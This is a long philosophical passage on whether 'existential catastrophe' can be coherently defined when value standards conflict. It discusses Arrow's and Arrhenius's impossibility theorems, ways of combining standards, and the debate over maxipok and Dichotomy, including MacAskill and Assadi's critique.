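Disagreement would matter less if there were a fair way to combine everyone's rankings into one. The best-known result about this comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow looked for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the alternatives and returns a ranking for society. In its modern form, the theorem is that with at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule meets all of these conditions:

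- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

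(Arrow's original version had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. Moving an alternative up in people's rankings must never count against it, and no social preference may hold regardless of what people want.)

The independence condition is the least obvious of these, and Arrow motivates it with a points system. Each of three voters gives their first choice four points, their second three, and so on. Two of them rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. x wins with 10 points, and z gets 8. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though every voter preferred x to y. If futures were ranked this way, an event could change which remaining future is best by ruling out one that nobody would have chosen.

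To prove this for two people, Ada and Ben, suppose society sides with Ada when she prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x. Let Ada rank the alternatives x, y, z and Ben rank them y, z, x. Society prefers x to y because Ada does, and y to z because they both do, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. But only Ada prefers x to z, so by independence she must get her way whenever they disagree about x and z. Repeating the argument with other rankings gives her every other pair too, which makes her a dictator. The same argument applies to Ben, so if neither is a dictator, society must be indifferent whenever they disagree. Now let Ada rank the alternatives x, y, z and Ben rank them z, x, y. Society prefers x to y because they both do, and is indifferent between y and z because they disagree, so it must prefer x to z. But they also disagree about x and z, so society must be indifferent between those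 two, which is a contradiction.

For several reasons, this falls short of proving that "what humanity values" is meaningless, though sceptical philosophers might take it as proof.

The theorem is about rules that must work for any rankings people might have, and people's actual rankings may be easier to combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite point. Preferences about how much control to hand over to machines might fit this pattern, but preferences about the whole long-term future probably don't, because futures differ in so many ways. However, there is evidence from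 organised public deliberation that discussion can sometimes move people closer to it.

The rules Arrow considered also use only rankings. Arrow restates the result as holding if we exclude comparisons between how much different people gain or lose. If those comparisons are allowed, many rules become available, such as adding up everyone's welfare. Amartya Sen showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result, because the strengths must also be comparable between people. This matters for existential catastrophe because a standard that suits Greaves's test already supplies the sizes of gains and losses, but not a way to compare them with those of another standard.

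Arrow excluded what he called the Platonic case, in which there is a social good that does not depend on anyone's desires. So his theorem doesn't apply to Bostrom's "ethically warranted" standard unless what is warranted must be derived from people's preferences. The theorem may not apply to conflicts between moral criteria either. Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria doesn't need to work for every possible combination of rankings.

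### What Arrhenius's theorem shows

A more troubling result concerns a single person's convictions. Nearly any comparison between long-term futures involves different numbers of people, and population ethics studies how to make these comparisons. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves that no ranking of populations by how good they are satisfies all five of his conditions. Each condition has an "other things being equal" clause, and there are exact versions without vague phrases such as "very high".

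- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General non-extreme priority:** for some number n, giving n people very good lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off, whoever else exists.
- **Non-elitism:** making one well-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
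- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of people with some negative level of welfare such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak quality addition:** for any existing population, there is some group with very good lives, and some group with terrible lives, such that adding the first is at least as good as adding the second along with any number of lives barely worth living.

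Ranking populations by total welfare violates the last condition. Enough lives barely worth living will add up to more welfare than any fixed number of wonderful lives, even after subtracting the suffering of the people with terrible lives.

The proof builds four populations:

1. a huge population in which every life is barely worth living
2. a group with wonderful lives and a smaller group who suffer
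3. some of those wonderful lives and a group whose lives are barely worth living
4. a population as large as the first, in which everyone is slightly better off than anyone in the first.

The conditions imply that 1 is at least as good as 2, 2 is at least as good as 3, and 3 is at least as good as 4. But egalitarian dominance implies that 4 is better than 1.

The theorem holds even if the ranking leaves some pairs unranked, though the ranking must be transitive. It also holds if we can measure and compare everyone's welfare perfectly, which is the usual remedy for Arrow's problem. Some philosophers would give up transitivity, but Arrhenius points out that he has proved similar theorems elsewhere about what one ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. Those theorems lead to a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

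So no value standard respects all five convictions. Consistent standards exist, such as total welfare, but each must give up at least one of the five, and people disagree about which. For example, Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone who is suffering. He therefore rejects the idea that a satisfactory theory must allow such trades, which general non-extreme priority allows when the one other person's welfare is negative. Knutsson doesn't see the theorems as a reason to be gloomy about population ethics.

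The theorem also leaves open whether the consistent standards disagree about any particular event. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that all theories of population ethics recommend the same response to climate change, in which case the puzzles would remain hard but wouldn't matter in practice. Likewise, any standard that satisfies egalitarian dominance ranks a miserable tyranny, other things being equal, below a future in which the same number of people are all equally well off and better off than anyone under the tyranny. Egalitarian dominance doesn't determine how much worse the tyranny is.

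### Three standards and three futures

Even if everyone had a complete and consistent standard of value, their standards could differ. One person might judge the future by the total welfare of all beings, human or not, which is close to the simplified theory Bostrom works with. Another might judge it by human self-government, whose loss worries Kulveit and colleagues. A third might judge it by the continuity of present cultures. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes "the particular cultural traditions to which we belong".

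The scores in the table are invented. On every standard, extinction scores 0 and humanity's present prospects score 100. The threshold for an existential catastrophe is a 90% loss, so an event that would make an outcome certain is an existential catastrophe if that outcome scores below 10.

| Outcome | Total welfare | Human self-government | Continuity of cultures | Catastrophe on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
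| Miserable permanent tyranny | −50 | 0 | 5 | All three |
| Comfortable humans without control | 60 | 2 | 50 | Self-government only |
| Flourishing machine successors without humans | 140 | 0 | 0 | Self-government and continuity |

The tyranny is a catastrophe on all three standards. The comfortable future is a catastrophe only for someone who cares about self-government. The machine future is as bad as extinction on two standards but 40% better than present prospects on the third. Lowering the threshold to 50% changes none of these results, although the comfortable future is then exactly at the threshold for continuity.

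### Requiring every standard to agree

One way to repair the definition is to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it qualifies on every admissible standard, and not to count it if it qualifies on none. If it qualifies on only some, it is indeterminate whether it is an existential catastrophe. By this *every-standard rule*, the tyranny in the table is a catastrophe and the other two outcomes are indeterminate.

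Philosophers use a similar method, called supervaluation, to deal with vague words. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but there are many reasonable places to draw the line. Wherever we draw it, a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not. Whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw the line, so it is neither true nor false that he is bald. It is still true that he is either bald or not, because that holds wherever we draw the line.

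The same method lets us compare futures that we can't classify. All three standards rank the comfortable future above the tyranny, so we can choose between them without deciding whether the comfortable future is a catastrophe. Greaves treats probabilities similarly. If the evidence permits more than one set of probabilities, and an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe on only some of them, Greaves accepts that the verdict may be indeterminate.

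The comparison with baldness is imperfect because people don't much care where baldness starts and would happily accept an official number. Someone who regards the machine future as the end of everything worthwhile doesn't think that people who welcome it have merely chosen a different cutoff. If there is a correct standard, as a believer in objective moral truth may hold, then the machine future definitely is or isn't a catastrophe, and "indeterminate" can only mean that people haven't agreed. Such a person can still use the rule to record which claims don't depend on the dispute.

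Bostrom's comparison with "democracy" supports the same conclusion. In it, a black hole is a clear case that needs no normative judgement. Calling the miserable tyranny a catastrophe does require a value judgement, but people with quite different values share it. The every-standard rule needs only this kind of agreement, so a definition can be evaluative and still have cases that nobody seriously contests.

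How much this helps depends on how many futures fall in the middle. If nearly all of them were either superb or almost worthless on every standard, few verdicts would be indeterminate. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against relying on such a sharp division, partly because the division no longer holds once we account for uncertainty about which moral view is right.

Indeterminate cases also affect estimates of risk. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 3%, the tyranny 2%, the comfortable future 10% and the machine future 5%. The probability of a definite existential catastrophe is then 5%, and the probability of an indeterminate case is 15%. The total risk is 5% if the only standard is total welfare, 10% if it is continuity and 20% if it is self-government. Two people may therefore publish very different estimates of existential risk even though they assign the same probability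 to each future.

A more permissive rule would count an event as a catastrophe if it were one under even a single admissible standard. This resembles Bostrom's advice to treat a future as a risk when it *might* be existentially bad, but it is too broad as a definition of catastrophe. Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing people from transforming human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, and he acknowledges that people will contest the value of such transformations. If the transformation were a catastrophe under one admissible standard and permanently preventing it were a catastrophe under another, the permissive rule would count both as catastrophes.

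### Which standards are admissible

Deciding which standards go on the list takes another value judgement. Arrow discusses the same problem with preferences. Many people think some preferences shouldn't count because they concern matters that are none of the person's business. But there is no formal difference between objecting to factory smoke that ruins one's garden and objecting to the religion of people on another continent. Arrow writes that deciding which of these is relevant "is itself a value judgment".

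However, this judgement is easier than the one it replaces. Putting human self-government on the list only requires accepting it as a serious view about what matters, not as the right one. People who reject each other's standards can often agree that a view is serious.

If two people's lists of standards have at least one standard in common, they can never reach opposite definite verdicts about an event, because the event would have to be both a catastrophe and not a catastrophe on the standard they share. Adding a standard to a list can make a definite verdict indeterminate, but it can't turn "catastrophe" into "not a catastrophe".

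The opposite danger is admitting too few standards. No standard satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions, so a list restricted to standards that do would be empty. Every event would then be a catastrophe on all the admitted standards, since there are none on which it isn't one, and also a catastrophe on none of them. The rule would therefore classify every event as both a catastrophe and not a catastrophe. Any workable list has to include standards that conflict with something most people believe.

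The more obvious worry is that the list of standards is too long. If it includes a standard proposed by the tyrant, on which only the glory of the regime matters, the tyranny scores 1,000 on that standard and is no longer a definite catastrophe. A single eccentric standard can block any verdict in this way.

Vetoes of this kind also arise in voting theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Allan Gibbard studied what happens to Arrow's theorem when society's indifference need not be transitive but the other conditions stay the same. The only rules that meet these conditions are what Gibbard called liberum veto oligarchies. Society prefers x to y whenever every member of some group does, and never prefers x to y if any member of that group strictly prefers y. The every-standard rule treats all the admissible standards as members of such a group. This arrangement is reasonable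 when the group is small and its members have something in common, but unworkable when anyone can join.

One natural way to limit the veto is to exclude some standards, for example by requiring that people could hold them without false beliefs and defend them to those who would live under the result. The tyrant's standard might well fail this test, but someone else will propose a stricter or looser one. Another is to let a large majority of standards decide, so that an event counts as a catastrophe if it is one according to standards with, say, 95% of the total weight. This prevents one person with eccentric values from blocking a verdict, but someone has to assign the weights, and a person could gain influence by dividing one standard into several slightly different ones. Both methods still involve value judgements, but they can make the choice of standards acceptable to people with different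 values.

### Leaving the verdict to each valuer

A simpler response is to stop looking for a common verdict and say whose standard we are using. The machine future is then a catastrophe by the standard of human self-government but not by the standard of total welfare. Bostrom did not take this approach, but thought it might suit an adviser to a particular decision-maker. Greaves already makes the verdict relative to an evaluator in another way, because people with different evidence have different expected values.

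Verdicts relative to a standard are clear, and one person with unusual values cannot block them. But they make real disagreements disappear. If Kulveit and colleagues mean "a catastrophe by our standard" and Barnett means "not a catastrophe by mine", both can be right. Yet they plainly think they disagree about whether people should try to prevent such a future. Relativizing also makes the tyranny a success by the tyrant's standard, and its victims have no verdict independent of a standard to appeal to. Nor does it help someone whose own values don't settle whether an outcome is a catastrophe.

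As Greaves notes, people with different values will disagree under any definition, either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad such catastrophes are. Relative verdicts at least show which disagreement is happening. The every-standard rule can then be used to summarize these verdicts by picking out the ones that everyone on the list shares.

### Averaging

The last option is to average the scores. If the three standards in the table count equally, the tyranny averages −15 (a loss of 115%), the comfortable future about 37 (63%) and the machine future about 47 (53%). This removes the indeterminate cases. At a 90% threshold only the tyranny is a catastrophe, and at a 50% threshold all three outcomes are.

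These numbers depend on an assumption about how the standards compare. Each standard has its own unit, and the standards themselves don't determine how many units of self-government are worth one of welfare. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates the problem with two people's preferences. From those preferences alone, it makes no sense to claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The table sets extinction at 0 and present prospects at 100 on every standard. This was convenient for the test, but it amounts to assuming that humanity's survival with its present prospects matters equally on all three.

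There are other ways to match the scales. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes one that gives every standard the same distance between its best and worst outcomes, and another that does the same for its best and average outcomes. A third gives every standard the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread around their average. The next table applies all three to the same scores, treating extinction, present prospects and the three outcomes as the only possibilities and weighting them equally. It shows the average loss as a share of the loss from extinction.

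| How the scales are matched | Tyranny | Comfortable, no control | Machine successors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction to present prospects | 115% | 63% | 53% |
| Worst to best (range) | 108% | 67% | 71% |
| Average to best | 113% | 63% | 59% |
| Equal variance | 109% | 66% | 69% |

Although nobody's values change between rows, the machine future is better than the comfortable one in the first and third rows and worse in the second and fourth. With the threshold at 60%, the machine future is a catastrophe in only two of the four rows.

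The results can also depend on outcomes that have nothing to do with the event. If we add a hell that scores −1,000 on total welfare and 0 on the other two standards, matching by range compresses the other welfare scores into a much smaller part of the scale, which gives welfare less influence on the average. The loss from the machine future then rises from 71% to 94%, making it a catastrophe even at the 90% threshold.

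*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variance as the most plausible way to give every person or theory an equal say. However, matching by variance also depends on which outcomes are in the set. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post that reports joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, states that no method can respect unanimous preferences, avoid dictatorship and ignore irrelevant alternatives all at once. It says the search for a principled way to match scales has in a sense failed. Averaging thus runs into much the same obstacle that Arrow found for rankings. It also can't be used with standards that only rank outcomes, because they don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

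For some events, the verdict is the same whatever weights and scales are used. As long as extinction is worse than present prospects on every standard, the average loss is a weighted average of the losses on the separate standards, and changing the scales only changes the weights. The tyranny's losses are 150%, 100% and 95%, so its average loss is above 90% whatever the weights. The machine future's losses are −40%, 100% and 100%, so its average loss can be almost anything between −40% and 100%, depending on the weights. Apart from ties, the every-standard rule gives a definite verdict in exactly those cases where the choice of weights and scales makes no difference.

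## How exact the value standard has to be

How often a disagreement about standards changes a verdict depends partly on how the possible futures compare in value. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, scored so that extinction is 0 and a near-best future is 100. Any future that scores below 50 counts as a catastrophe, and the standard may misjudge any score by up to 20 points.

| Pattern | True scores | Futures the rough standard could misclassify |
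| --- | --- | --- |
| Two clusters | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 94, 96, 97, 99, 100 | None |
| Even spread | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | Four (35, 45, 55 and 65) |

With two clusters, we could also put the threshold anywhere from 25 to 70 without changing what counts as a catastrophe. But lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 cuts the number of catastrophes from five to one if the values are evenly spread.

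We also don't need a scale of value if futures fall into two clusters. If every future is worth either nothing or some large amount V, the expected value of a prospect is V times the probability of a good future. Whatever V is, the best prospect is the one most likely to lead to a good future, so we only have to know which futures are good. If there is a third, middling kind of future, we also have to know whether it is worth 5% of V or 80%.

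### Maxipok

Maxipok, the principle that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, needs only this two-way sorting. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb "at best", and supports it by pointing to how many people could live in the future. If Earth alone could support another 10^16 human lives, then reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

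But making that future better by one part in a hundred million would be worth just as much. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) made this point about "trajectory changes", which are lasting changes to how the future unfolds. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and lasting improvements to social norms or political institutions are milder ones. The size of the future makes all of them important, so it doesn't show that preventing catastrophes should come first.

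Bostrom replied by e-mail that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to only "do what is best" and is perfectly sterile. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they vary continuously, people need "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a division: extinction is "quite dichotomous", and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible path over time. But he accepted that factors such as global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question, and replied that without high confidence in convergence, the size of the future alone can't show that existential risk matters most.

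### A safer but slightly worse future

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi published in January 2026, turns this exchange into a precise argument against maxipok. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The difference that the action makes to expected value is

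(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, so it leaves out any good an action does by making catastrophes less bad.

In the Strong World Government case, forming a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the future's value by 5%. If a full future is worth 1, the government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the probability of catastrophe, so they form the government anyway.

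Choosing correctly requires a much more exact standard of value than applying maxipok does. To apply maxipok, people only have to know that life under the world government wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, which is obvious if the loss is anywhere near 5%. To choose correctly, they have to know whether the loss is more or less than 1%. If their values imply only that it is between 0% and 10%, they can apply maxipok but can't tell which choice is correct.

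### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind maxipok *Dichotomy*. It holds that the difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this assumption, the difference has a substantial probability of being close to zero, a substantial probability of being very high, and little probability of being anything in between. Nobody can move the future outside these two clusters.

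A more precise version of maxipok is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with a near-best overall impact must have an existential impact that is almost as close to the best. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This version follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters.

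MacAskill and Assadi regard these extra assumptions as fairly innocuous, but the second has to be stronger than it sounds. The clusters must be narrow compared with the changes in extinction risk that people can actually make, not just compared with the gap between them. Suppose the good cluster runs from 90 to 100 and the gap is 90. Falling from 100 to 95 is then as bad as a rise of five percentage points in the risk of extinction. If the most anyone can do is lower that risk by one percentage point, differences inside the good cluster still matter more.

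Even loose clusters may seem unlikely, since a dictator with permanent control of the world could want the best possible future, the worst, or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi still think the case for Dichotomy deserves a careful answer, and they examine three ways of defending it.

### Whether good civilizations converge

Under Bostrom's idea about the best possible path, outcomes would fall into two clusters if every civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

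The dictator is a problem for this idea too. An immortal dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Competition and cultural evolution couldn't force a ruler without rivals towards any particular kind of society. Even without a dictator, future people might understand these pressures well enough to prevent them.

A better argument for convergence is that people gain less from each extra pound they spend on themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is the number of pounds they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on doing good. An extra pound spent on doing good always adds 0.001, while an extra pound spent on themselves adds about 1/x, which falls below 0.001 once x passes 1,000. They therefore spend the first £1,000 on themselves and the rest on doing good. If they have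 £500, they spend it all on themselves, but if they have £1 million, they give away 99.9%. If future people are enormously rich and nearly all of them care a little about morality, most of the resources in the universe might go to moral ends.

But some selfish desires may never be satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Others could be satisfied for one person but not for many at once. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world stops wanting more money after overtaking everyone else, but if many people want this, none of them can stop accumulating it. People may also have mistaken moral aims and spend their vast wealth on endless temples to their god.

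A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, replied that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than to help cows or chickens in particular, should come to agree as they share what they know. This is a reason to expect their futures to be similar, but not necessarily good. If everyone agreed on the temples, the surviving futures would form a single cluster, and one judgement about temples would decide whether nearly all of them were catastrophes.

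### Whether value has an upper limit

Another way to get two clusters is to suppose that there is a limit to how good a future can be. In one possible future, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, science is advancing, nature has been restored and animals suffer little. Intuitively, nobody should give up this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good. If value has a limit and most surviving civilizations get close to it, nearly every future is either worthless or close to the best possible.

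The value of a future is f(s), where s is total wellbeing and f keeps rising but never exceeds a fixed limit. One example is f(s) = s/(s + 1), which never reaches 1. With this function, a civilization with 10 units of wellbeing has a value of 0.91 and one with 100 units has a value of 0.99, so ten times the wellbeing adds only about 0.08 to the value.

However, f applies to all the wellbeing in the universe. If alien civilizations already have 1,000 units, the larger human civilization adds about nine times as much value as the smaller one, and the values of the futures are spread out again. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises this problem in general terms and adds that it seems absurd for today's decisions to depend on how happy aliens or ancient societies were. The limit also has to be low enough for most futures to get near it, but not so low that the world is already near it and has little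 to gain from survival.

A hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, so it is hard to believe that the badness of a future has a limit. Futures in which humanity survives could then fall anywhere from slightly bad to unimaginably bad. If a good society in one solar system is close to the upper limit of value, while suffering could spread across roughly 10^22 star systems, even a minuscule chance of the worst outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this might try to bring about extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

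A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that such hells are likely, because people whose lives were worse than death could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone created deliberately as a threat. The argument assumes that people control whether they go on living, which might not be true of digital minds owned by someone else.

MacAskill continued to explore limits to value in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), published three months after the paper. It proposes that each region of the space of possible experiences can contribute only so much value. Near-copies of an experience add less and less, so a varied world is better than one with the same total wellbeing and little variety. Such a limit needn't make near-best futures easy to reach, because a galaxy of happy but almost identical minds would leave most possible kinds of experience unrealised.

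### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

Perhaps one use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call its product "valorium". On a view where only pleasure matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computation generates the most pleasure per joule. If so, a civilization that makes something else achieves almost nothing compared with the enormously good future it could have had by making valorium.

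The claim is roughly that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as valuable, per unit, as the average of the other positive uses that future people are likely to choose. The word "likely" matters because people can deliberately produce arrangements of matter that are rare among the possible ones. Almost every possible arrangement is worthless, but people can still make valuable ones, just as General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car.

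The evidence about pleasure is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi suggest comparing a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had.

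But people may be poor judges of experiences that no human has had. Evolution made terrible pain easier to produce than great joy, because an animal can lose everything in a minute but can't gain nearly as much that quickly. Other kinds of minds might not have this limitation. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim. If value includes more than pleasure, they find it even harder to assess. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

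### Why the clusters depend on the standard

This makes it hard to use Dichotomy against the incoherence objection. How far apart the futures are depends on the value standard, which weakens the possible reply that they are so far apart that even a crude standard can sort them.

Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* discusses an "easygoing liberalism" on which a future is at least mostly great if people are rich and free to live as they like. On this view, the happy society of a hundred billion people belongs in the top cluster. To someone who judges futures by total wellbeing across the universe, the same society may be worth less than a billionth as much as a flourishing galaxy, which puts it in the bottom cluster with extinction. People who hold either view can easily sort futures into two clusters by their own standard, but they disagree about which cluster this society belongs in.

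The comments on *Past and future trajectory changes*, an earlier EA Forum post, contain a similar disagreement. One commenter thought that humanity could survive in many ways, almost all of them worth about 0% of the best possible future. In the commenter's example, our descendants try hard to give all sentient beings great lives but mistakenly stay biological instead of becoming digital, and so need perhaps a thousand times the resources for the same wellbeing. The post's author replied that they weren't utilitarian enough to value a universe full of happy biological beings at roughly nothing, even if staying biological was a mistake.

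A two-cluster view therefore protects the non-extinction claim from imprecision, but not from disagreement about what matters. If one person's values conflict, being able to apply each of the conflicting standards easily doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Divided resources

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of the universe, and only some of them might produce it. If the groups that produce it control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one, and any other share is possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a division could last indefinitely, because distance may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker. Slightly increasing the share that goes to people with better values would then permanently improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

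A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that dividing resources among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect, because good and bad choices would average out. Suppose each group controls an equal share and independently has a 50% chance of making valorium. With four groups, the standard deviation of the future's value is 25 percentage points. With 10,000, it is half a percentage point, so nearly every surviving future is worth about 50%, and the main thing left to influence is whether anyone survives.

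But the averaging works only if the groups' choices are independent. If they all inherit similar laws or use similar AI advisers, they may make the same mistakes. People could also still shift the average by raising every group's chance from 50% to 51%. That would reliably add about one point to the value of the future, as much as lowering the risk of extinction by two percentage points would add in this example.

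Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually fade, including those of dictatorships and changes in values. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against stored originals. They think a lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They also point out that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right goal would be the survival of any civilization that humans started. An AI takeover wouldn't prevent that even if it killed everyone, so this defence of maxipok would remove the case for working on AI alignment.

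### Uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi argue that people should be unsure about all of these questions, and that this uncertainty makes Dichotomy less plausible. If someone gives equal credence to a theory on which 2% of futures have middling value and a theory on which 60% do, they should give a middling future a probability of 31%.

This averaging could mislead if the best futures would be far more valuable on the two-cluster theory, since that theory would then dominate any calculation of expected value. Some methods of matching value scales between theories do make the best futures much better if valorium exists. But these methods give even more weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 100,000 times better than the rest, and more again to one on which they are ten billion times better. Unless confidence in these theories falls as fast as the multipliers rise, the expected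 value has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the methods give too much weight to extreme theories.

### Maxipok as a heuristic

Some replies to the paper accept much of this and still defend maxipok. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that we should judge it by how often it is good advice compared with other rules, so one case where it fails is not enough to reject it. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, that most things that could permanently move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes.

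This weaker claim allows exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between good and bad civilizations, and might be enough to guide many decisions. But it still depends on the value standard, because someone with easygoing values will think that many permanent arrangements lose far less than 90% of the possible value.

Another commenter pointed out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. This is a good practical argument for preventing extinction, but a weaker one for preventing flawed futures in which people survive, because the three governments would first have to agree on which futures are flawed.

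Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, would exclude from existential catastrophe futures that last until the end of the universe but contain less welfare than people had hoped for. Arepo argues that people should use sharp categories only for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and not for things that differ mainly in degree, such as mountains and hills. Including these futures makes it unclear how much welfare must be missing for a future to count as a catastrophe.

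### How many cases become borderline

A model in *No Easy Eutopia* shows how much the threshold matters when values vary continuously. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that does well on most factors can therefore still lose nearly all its value because one factor is low. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.031, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

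Suppose that survival is certain and an event fixes one of these futures permanently. If Greaves's threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, about 60% of the possible futures count as existential catastrophes, compared with about 32% if it is 90%. The verdict on more than a quarter of futures therefore depends only on the threshold. If half of all futures were worth 0 and the other half 1, the same half would be catastrophes at both thresholds.

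Disagreement about which factors to include has an even larger effect. Suppose the prosperous but disempowered future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.004 on the fifth, human self-government. Its value is about 0.0026, a loss of 92%, so it is a catastrophe at either threshold. Someone who leaves self-government out gives it a value of 0.66, more than ten times the 0.0625 they would expect from an average future. A person whose values don't determine whether self-government belongs on the list has no answer to whether this future is a catastrophe. By contrast, a miserable tyranny that scores 0.1 on every factor is a catastrophe at both thresholds whether or not self-government counts.

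MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with a priority on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Identifying these events requires much finer judgements than deciding whether a future has lost most of its value. People could sometimes avoid such fine judgements by looking for changes of any size that are improvements on every admissible standard. But when an improvement competes with a reduction in extinction risk, as in the world government case, they need to know how large the improvement is.

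## Potential as the ability to reflect and choose later

Perhaps no one alive today can make such fine judgements. Bostrom suggests a view of existential risk that would leave them to people who know more. Our present understanding of what is valuable "might well be confused", he writes, and we may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is great value in keeping, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. On this view, an existential catastrophe destroys the ability to find out what is worth doing and then do it. People could perhaps tell that they had lost this ability without having rated any of the futures it might have led to.

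### Keeping options alive

Bostrom describes the state that humanity should try to reach by four conditions:

- People have far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than they do now.
- They are far better at solving problems of global coordination.
- They have far greater technology and physical resources.
- Getting there has not corrupted their values, and has perhaps improved them.

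Coordination and technology give humanity more options, understanding shows people what each option would involve, and uncorrupted values make them more likely to want the good ones. People shouldn't necessarily pursue all four as fast as possible, because a technology that let any small group destroy civilization would be fatal if it arrived before the coordination needed to control it. They shouldn't stand still either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could burn just enough fuel to hover but would crash when the fuel ran out. The rocket does better to burn fuel faster and reach space.

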